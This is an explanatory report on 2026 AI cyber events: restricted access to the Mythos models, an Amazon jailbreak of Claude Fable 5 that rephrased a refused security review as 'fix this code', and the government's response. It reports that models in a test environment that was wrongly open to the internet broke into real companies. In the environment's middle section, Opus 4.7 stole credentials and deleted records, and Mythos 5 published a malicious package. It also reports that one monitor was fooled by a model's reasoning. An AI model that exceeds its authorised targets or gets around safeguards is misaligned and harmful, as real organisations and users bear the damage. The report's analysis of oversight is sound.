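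When exploits are easy to produce, the time after a patch is released is more dangerous. With open-source software, an attacker can read the patch to see what the maintainers changed, then attack users who have not installed it. Anthropic usually waits before it publishes the full technical details, but a capable model may be able to work out an exploit from the patch alone. Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched because maintainers have released fixes, but notes that users may not have installed them.

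### Who benefits from restricted access

Anthropic argues that Mythos should be restricted because defenders need time. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If everyone had received Mythos in April, attackers, who need only one usable flaw, could have started searching on the same day as the defenders who have to write the patches.

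Some defenders used the head start well. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the share of false alarms lower than with human testers. Both companies maintain their own code and can decide what to fix first. But the head start was short, because within months OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI jailbroke, matched Mythos on a long simulated cyberattack.

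Smaller firms had to wait for most of the year, but they can now apply for Defense Access, where Anthropic aims to answer within days, or buy findings from a Daybreak partner. Independent researchers still cannot get Red Team Access, even though solo bounty hunters have long been an important source of reports of software flaws. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, because it can enforce contracts and account controls more easily with a company than with an individual. A better rule might admit individuals whom an established bounty programme can vouch for.

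The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, so the programme is no longer as American as its list of launch partners suggested. However, defenders outside the US still face a difficulty, because Anthropic reviews new applicants for Specialized Access with the US government. A European grid operator that wants to test its own equipment with the least restricted model may therefore need Washington's approval. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also take over admissions, which would be fairer to foreign applicants and would relieve Anthropic of choosing between its own customers.

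Unpaid maintainers have the strongest complaint, because other people's access creates work for them. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, provides $35 million for open-source security, and maintainers can apply for access to Anthropic's models. But that money and the $100 million for Glasswing come as credits for using Claude, while the cash donations amount to $4 million. Credits can pay for a draft patch but not for a volunteer's time to check that it doesn't break anything, and Anthropic itself says human time is the bottleneck.

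Sharing the work may help more. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects turn findings into fixes. According to ITPro, more than 30 projects had signed up by June, including curl and the programming language Python. That month around 20 organisations, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Google, launched Akrites under the Linux Foundation. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes it as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, with one standard process for disclosing flaws. A maintainer who now gets reports of the same flaw from several companies, each with its own deadline, could deal with one team instead.

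## When a partner's test reached real organisations

Developers also hire outside firms to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. A firm builds a network for a fictional company, and the developer supplies a model without its cyber safeguards. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during such tests. Irregular built the test environments for all four.

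Irregular is a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees. Investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own test environments and attacked Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular was not involved. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents.

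### What Anthropic found

Anthropic keeps transcripts of what the model writes and does in its tests. It searched those from 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 23 July, the first day of the search, it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

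All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to it. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look, so Claude had no list of permitted targets to check a system against.

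In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but this never made it stop. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

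Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

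In July, Anthropic called all this closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, since the models had been told something false. It partly retracted that view in September, after its researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original test may have been luck.

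Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A plain statement of which systems were in scope would have been easy to add, and might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the three incidents.

### The case that the first search missed

In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR to examine found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had not covered. In one of these, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search could miss such runs because it covered only those in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, and the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which environments had it.

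Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The search's use of Claude to judge Claude is a reasonable concern. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The large search did find that incident again, however, and it was the only case where anyone could check whether this weakness would make the search fail.

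The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes cases that Anthropic disclosed later and considers less serious than the break-ins. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder case, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

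Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on Monday 27 July. By Wednesday, Irregular had told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet from the same environment. Irregular also told Meta and Google about their cases.

| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned | Real organisations that its models entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July; the fourth case in September | Three in the July cases, and others in the January case |
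| OpenAI | From Irregular, on 29 July | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | From Irregular | First week of August | One company |
| Google | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September | Three companies |

OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta's model also broke into a real company with the fictional target's name. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* identifies that model as Muse Spark 1.1.

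Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that one company had the same name as the fictional target, and that Gemini entered the other two with login details it had found in public code repositories. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real.

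A name clash occurred at all four developers, and Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain. Models from several competing developers may therefore have broken into the same company. Because the developers' figures may overlap, adding them up does not give the number of victims, and Irregular has not published a total.

### Who was supposed to check

Irregular built the environment, which had internet access, but Anthropic wrote a prompt describing it as having none. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. Someone could have found it before the first run by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called such checks "basic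 control measures".

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the name clash. The scenario was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular says it normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but this domain was not widely known and its initial review missed it. The models had received the fictional target's internal network addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the simulation.

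Irregular also says the whole issue came from a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The name clash cannot explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. All the incidents shared the open connection, and without it the name clash would have been harmless.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found another problem with the explanation. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he says that Irregular gives three different reasons for the clash: a human mistake, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is written. Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run helps most with the last of these, but the company does not say whether that is what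 happened.

Neither company watched the runs closely enough to notice the break-ins as they happened. Irregular argues that such monitoring is difficult. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a test involves at least thousands of simulations. Hacking exercises are full of activity that looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms constantly. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who read 100 transcripts at random would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one.

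This is a good explanation of why spot checks failed, but a weaker excuse for the lack of an alarm. In an environment that is supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, so a monitor can flag it without any judgement about whether the action is a legitimate part of the exercise. There was also time to react, since the affected Claude runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

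UK AISI had a similar problem that summer but noticed it within three days, while Irregular and its clients had missed theirs for months. It had deliberately given the models internet access in a cyber test that began on 25 July, and they went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Mythos 5, for example, sent phishing emails to real software developers. On 28 July, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI had also failed to tell the models clearly how they could use the internet.

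Meta blamed its contractor for the internet access. Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which seems closer to the right standard. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents. A developer that removes a model's safeguards for a test can rely only on isolation and the model's own judgement, so it should run its own test of the isolation, even if another company built the environment.

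Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck said in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) that "a model's own judgment is not a containment control." Gemini had already entered the three companies' systems when it stopped, and Anthropic's reruns suggest that a model which stops once may not stop the next time. Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security at Google, was still right to say that the events showed the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly.

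### One supplier for several developers

A test environment is expensive to build, and few organisations have the skill to do it well. Besides Irregular, an AI executive quoted by CNBC named METR and Apollo Research. A firm like Irregular has good reason to reuse a scenario for several clients, and this also makes results easier to compare across models. But each client then gets the same faulty connection and badly chosen name.

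Running a test many times makes a rare fault likely to cause harm somewhere. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes wrong, the upper limit Irregular gives, and the firm runs 5,000 simulations for each of four developers. It should expect two bad runs across all four, although any one developer might see none. Irregular also usually tests at least one older model for comparison with each new one, which adds more runs.

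Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the public mistook a problem at one supplier for a string of separate escapes. This is right about the open connection but less convincing about the models, because Anthropic later found serious faults in how its own models had behaved after they got online.

Sharing a supplier also made the problem easier to find and fix. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and closing one connection protected all of Irregular's clients. Without that warning, other developers might have had to search their own transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few could have matched Anthropic's effort.

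The public did not get the same warning. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. Its August post then said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. Google, which Irregular had told in late July, did not confirm its three cases until September. A shared supplier may therefore know how far a problem extends long before the public does, while each client decides when to speak.

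### Telling the victims

Anthropic contacted the three organisations it had found in its July search on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. Neither of the two it initially reached had noticed the intrusion. The warnings came more than three months after a break-in in April and more than six months after the one in January. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic did not connect it with the test until July.

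Such delays matter because stolen credentials may remain usable until their owner changes them. A company that doesn't know about a break-in also can't check its records or warn its customers. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk, so those users may also have had an interest in knowing about the test.

OpenAI, Google and Irregular all say the affected parties have been told. Irregular does not say who told them or when. It says in its post that it has no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems", but its customers are the developers. Woodward thought the sentence was probably true but could mislead readers, because the break-ins hit other companies.

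Google told The Guardian that it had seen no need for a public announcement because its model had done no damage to the three companies. If the victims knew, they could at least protect themselves. But early damage assessments can be wrong, as the later findings about Opus 4.7 show, and developers have an interest in low estimates. The Trump administration has since told AI companies to notify victims of such incidents.

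Developers and testers could agree in advance which of them will warn an affected company. The tester is often the better choice because it can see when models from several clients have attacked the same company, which may otherwise get several incomplete warnings. The developer would still have to supply its transcripts, and Irregular says the rules for sharing such evidence must be agreed before an incident.

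### What the companies changed

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had also cut off internet access for every model it tests and did not plan to restore access until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular promised more manual review of what models do, a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with clients, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to publish a paper on safe testing. Woodward objected that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the changes and offered outsiders no way to verify them.

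OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside tests, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, what monitoring it expects, and when a tester must stop. Meta began an investigation and promised a full account once it had established the facts.

Anthropic expanded its monitoring and set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It says its new live monitors reliably catch and block the behaviour seen in the incidents. It also added a test that uses a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At that rate, the newer models still need a sealed environment.

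METR agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks. It may examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July, but The Next Web reported in September that the company had resumed them.

Irregular may find it hard to test without internet access for long. Real attackers use the internet, and the firm says some tests lose much of their value without it. UK AISI had left its connection open for the same reason. If testers restore access, they will need to limit which outside systems a model can reach and watch that traffic as it happens, since the model may not realise it has reached a real company's system, or may continue even if it does.

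## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got the newly released Claude Fable 5 to do something that its safeguards should have blocked, and they wrote a report about it. The US government responded by putting export controls on the model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials had never before used such powers against an AI model.

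### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic has documented the main dates, but accounts of what companies and officials told each other on 11 and 12 June come mostly from unnamed sources. Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and gives some Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards | Documented |
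| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells US officials about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, in several news reports |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies also call officials | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive | Documented |
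| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Suspension documented; hour from news reports |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Documented |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Documented |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Documented |

The directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national used either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American companies that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems.

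The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Jassy's conversations with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials prompted the order. Jassy told the officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get information that could aid cyberattacks, according to the Journal passage quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) adds, from the same report, that President Trump signed off on the decision. Reuters cited a single source, who said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

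*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on two sources familiar with Amazon. The sources say that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a previously scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

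Much less is known about the other callers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports calls from Amazon and at least five other companies, while GeekWire's retelling says at least five companies, including Amazon. CNAS writes that several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. But Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other callers may only have been passing on Amazon's concern, so the number of calls doesn't show how many separate findings there were.

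The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The company's source says the 1 p.m. call came without earlier notice or details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Other officials told the Journal they had tried for nearly 24 hours, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. That seems too long, because less than a day passed between the Thursday-night call that Axios describes and the directive. Nobody disputes that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily.

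Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were angry that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Amazon's report therefore appears to have triggered the order without being its only cause.

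*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a further claim from Semafor's unnamed sources that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This suspicion would make the haste much easier to understand. But Semafor could not establish the basis for it, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with the company.

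### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic and that Jassy's call came afterwards. They give no date for the notice and do not attribute the claim to a particular source. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had written in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. The Journal's account, as other outlets relay it, covers what Jassy told officials and does not settle the timing of that first contact.

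Anthropic had the report by 12 June, when it said it had reviewed the document it believed lay behind the order. It had shown the report to an outside expert before the order arrived. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so the written report probably came from Amazon. This doesn't prove that Anthropic received the report before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and Jassy raised the jailbreak that Thursday. Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days' notice, unless Amazon had tested the model before launch. That is barely enough time to reproduce a finding and decide how serious it is. Anthropic's policy at the time gave software maintainers 90 days before publication, though a weakness in a model with hundreds of millions of users may justify a much shorter wait, and telling an official privately is not the same as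 publishing.

### What the researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and has published the fullest description of it. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Through several manual steps, they then turned the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

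A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so its patch shows where the flaw was. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix another organisation's code can use the answer as a list of weaknesses to attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* fairly describes the capabilities that the jailbreak unlocked as dual-use.

Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw, known as a "proof of concept". Moussouris attributes more of the work to the researchers, describing scripts that a person could develop into a proof of concept. The difference matters because the model's ability to write one seems to have alarmed the White House most. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that intruders can use a proof of concept as a blueprint,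 but that security teams also need it to understand what they are defending against. He said that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs. GeekWire quotes him as saying this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information."

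Moussouris stresses that the report contains no new vulnerabilities in real code, which means the researchers' work did not itself put any software at greater risk. The lack of new vulnerabilities is weaker evidence about the technique, because testers choose known or planted flaws so that they can tell whether the model found them. A test of this design could not have found a new flaw in the planted code, and it provides little evidence of what the same request would produce on code that nobody had searched.

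### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, and that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks called the request reasonable and said that Anthropic's reaction was inconsistent with its reputation for safety (quoted in Reece, 2026).

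Anthropic's warnings are the best argument for the order. The company had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without restrictions, and then released one to the public behind safeguards. If a simple change of wording could defeat those safeguards, officials had reason to wonder what a determined attacker could get from the model. On the afternoon of 12 June, nobody in the government could be sure how much the technique would unlock. Officials could suspend the model and restore it later, whereas waiting risked irreversible harm, such as a cyberattack on a bank.

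This reasoning may also explain why the order covered only Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic produced a targeted fix within three weeks, which suggests that the request to repair the jailbreak was not absurd. But it could not have done so in 90 minutes, so in practice it had to either withdraw the model on 12 June or refuse.

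The order is harder to defend than the worry behind it. It barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from working on the models, as Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out to Reuters, while Anthropic already prohibited access from China. It cut off vetted users' access to Mythos 5, although the reported flaw was in the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos. The order also did not specify the security concern, so Anthropic could not tell what fix would satisfy the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for models that the public uses over the internet.

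### The case against the order

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order. It described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every frontier release, because every developer's safeguards have them. Anthropic had warned at launch that testers would find some. It relied on monitoring to catch anyone who exploited them, and had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to support this.

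Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a lawful, transparent process based on technical facts. It also had reason to feel ambushed, since, according to a source close to the company, it had told the government about the planned launch several times and nobody had objected. Anthropic had commercial reasons to play down the finding, because it had filed to list its shares and its newest product was offline, but its point about narrow jailbreaks could still be right.

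Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail at all, because defenders ask models to fix code and test the patch every day. She thinks any change that blocked such requests would make the model worse at defence. She compares the order with the export controls on "intrusion software" that countries adopted in 2013 under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on trade in weapons and dual-use technology. Those controls were worded so broadly that they also covered routine work such as reporting vulnerabilities, and Moussouris spent years helping the US government renegotiate them.

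Her expertise and access to the report make her the most valuable outside witness, though Anthropic chose her. According to Willison (2026), she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute, but these objections are not about her technical points.

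She is less convincing when she says there was no bypass. Fable 5 had refused to look for security flaws in the code, but it revealed them when the request was reworded. Under Anthropic's own scheme, this is a minor jailbreak. Her argument is strong on the separate question of whether the safeguards should have blocked the first request.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatures by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* says that Stamos had spoken with the technical staff involved, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report itself, and she acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not. The number of signatures therefore shows how much security professionals wanted the models back, but adds little to what is known about the jailbreak.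 The one claim in the letter that others could check was that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same thing.

### What Anthropic's retest settles

Anthropic checked this claim while the models were offline and published the results on 30 June. According to Anthropic, many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the flaws Fable 5 had found. All eight models it names, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration exploit.

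If the retest's results are right, the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not already get elsewhere. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7 and run it without Anthropic or the US government knowing, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept these answers from a criminal. The retest is evidence against the claim that this jailbreak exposed the special abilities of Mythos.

But Anthropic had a large stake in the outcome, and it chose the models and ran the test. Its post says what the models "could" do but doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. A weaker model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts "could" find it, but it is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. Anthropic also says that every model it tested reproduced the exploit, but only that "many" found the vulnerabilities, so some may have failed to find them.

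There are still some reasons to trust the result. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, either of which could have contradicted Anthropic. Other people can test the rival models, so a false claim would have been risky. Stamos and the letter's signatories had said much the same two weeks earlier. Techzine, though sceptical of Anthropic's motives, accepted that the jailbreak was minor at most, while admitting that outsiders knew little about it.

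The flaws themselves leave a larger gap. Some were already public and may have appeared in the models' training data. Strong and weak models will all do well on easy flaws. The retest therefore shows that Amazon's examples were within reach of weaker models, but not what Fable 5 would have revealed if asked to fix difficult code that no one had examined before. A real difference would be most likely to appear on such code, because the underlying model is better at finding flaws than any of those Anthropic compared it with.

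Stamos partly addressed this gap, saying that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. A better test would compare the jailbroken Fable 5, the unrestricted Mythos 5 and several weaker models on the same unpublished flaws, graded by difficulty, and someone other than Anthropic would run it. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models on the hard flaws, the administration's worry would have had little basis. If it came close to Mythos 5, the jailbreak would have been much more serious than Amazon's examples suggest.

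### The new classifier

Although Anthropic considered the behaviour routine defensive work, it worked closely with the government to train a new safety classifier to block it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. If the rate were exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the information revealed in those cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would be easier to detect through its monitoring.

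Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The fix therefore does very little to keep attackers from obtaining what is in the Amazon report. It mainly stops people from using the same request to reach any abilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

Moussouris had said that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", and the result is roughly what she predicted. The block works against the reported wording but makes the model less useful for defence, because extra false alarms mean that some programmers now get the weaker model when they ask for help with their own bugs. The block may still have been enough for the government, because officials could point to a repair when they lifted the controls.

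CAISI tested the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is a striking verdict on the old safeguards, since CAISI belongs to the department that had ordered the model offline because of a weakness in them, although strong safeguards can still have a narrow gap. The verdict comes from Anthropic's summary, published on the day the controls ended, and concerns the safeguards in general. It does not independently confirm the retest or the 99% figure.

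### Amazon as investor, host, customer and competitor

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that the company does not share details of those discussions. The statement does not confirm the testing or explain why Amazon took its findings to the government. It is best read as saying that Amazon, which has many public and private customers, answered officials who wanted to know about a risk. A source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on Fable 5, but the company has not confirmed this.

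In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and became its main cloud provider. Amazon's engineers also began building products with Claude. The investment has since grown to $13 billion, and GeekWire reports that up to $20 billion more may follow. Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service alongside its own competing models. Each of these roles gives Amazon reasons both to report a flaw in Claude and to keep quiet about it.

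| Amazon's role | Reasons to report | Reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | An early repair is cheaper than a disaster later | A scandal or a government order lowers the value of its stake |
| Cloud host and seller | Its customers, including governments, may suffer from an attack and blame Amazon | It cannot sell a model that is offline |
| Customer | Attackers could turn the model on Amazon's own systems | It may lose a tool that its engineers want |
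| Competitor | Restrictions on Claude could send buyers to Amazon's models | A strict precedent could later catch Amazon's models too |

Most of the reasons to report the flaw are reasons to tell Anthropic, which could fix it without publicity, and they do much less to explain why Amazon told the government. An investor concerned only with its shares would have warned only Anthropic. But Amazon also supplies government agencies, so it had reason to answer officials openly, and it would have looked very bad if an attack had followed and Amazon had known of the weakness. A competitor might also have welcomed the trouble for Anthropic.

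Amazon lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and when the model returned on 1 July, it came first to Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's cloud to follow as quickly as possible. This does not support the online speculation, relayed by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, that the episode conveniently strengthened Amazon's position as the preferred distributor of Anthropic's models. The idea that Amazon wanted to hurt a rival is not much stronger, because Amazon had invested $13 billion in the company it would have been damaging.

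The more innocent explanations are not well documented either. One is that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak by chance on a call about another subject, and the other is that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. Both could be true, but they come from people familiar with Amazon's side, who have an interest in making its part look accidental or dutiful. Jassy's reported concern about all frontier models would count against a plan to single out Anthropic, but it has the same kind of source. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad, but find it unclear whether he expected export controls to follow.

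Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after its first warnings. It later helped Anthropic review the report and joined it in drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. This cooperation suggests that the partnership survived, but it does not show why Amazon acted, because a company that had acted in good faith and one that regretted its mistake would both have cooperated. The rest of the public evidence does not establish Amazon's motive either, and the case against Amazon rests only on its interests.

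A tester's motives matter little to whether the jailbreak was real, since Anthropic could reproduce it. They matter more to how the tester describes a finding and whom it tells first, and most to whether it reports the finding at all. Outsiders can't tell when a partner with a conflict of interest withholds a finding, though they can examine one it reports. The same problem applies to Google, which is also an investor in Anthropic and whose Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

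The government's reaction may have made companies less likely to report problems to it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, and the same applies to their partners. Amazon now knows that talking to an official about a minor jailbreak can take a product it sells off the market for almost three weeks, so it has a stronger reason to tell only the developer next time. That would probably be enough for a finding this small, but officials might then hear about a serious one too late.

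## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

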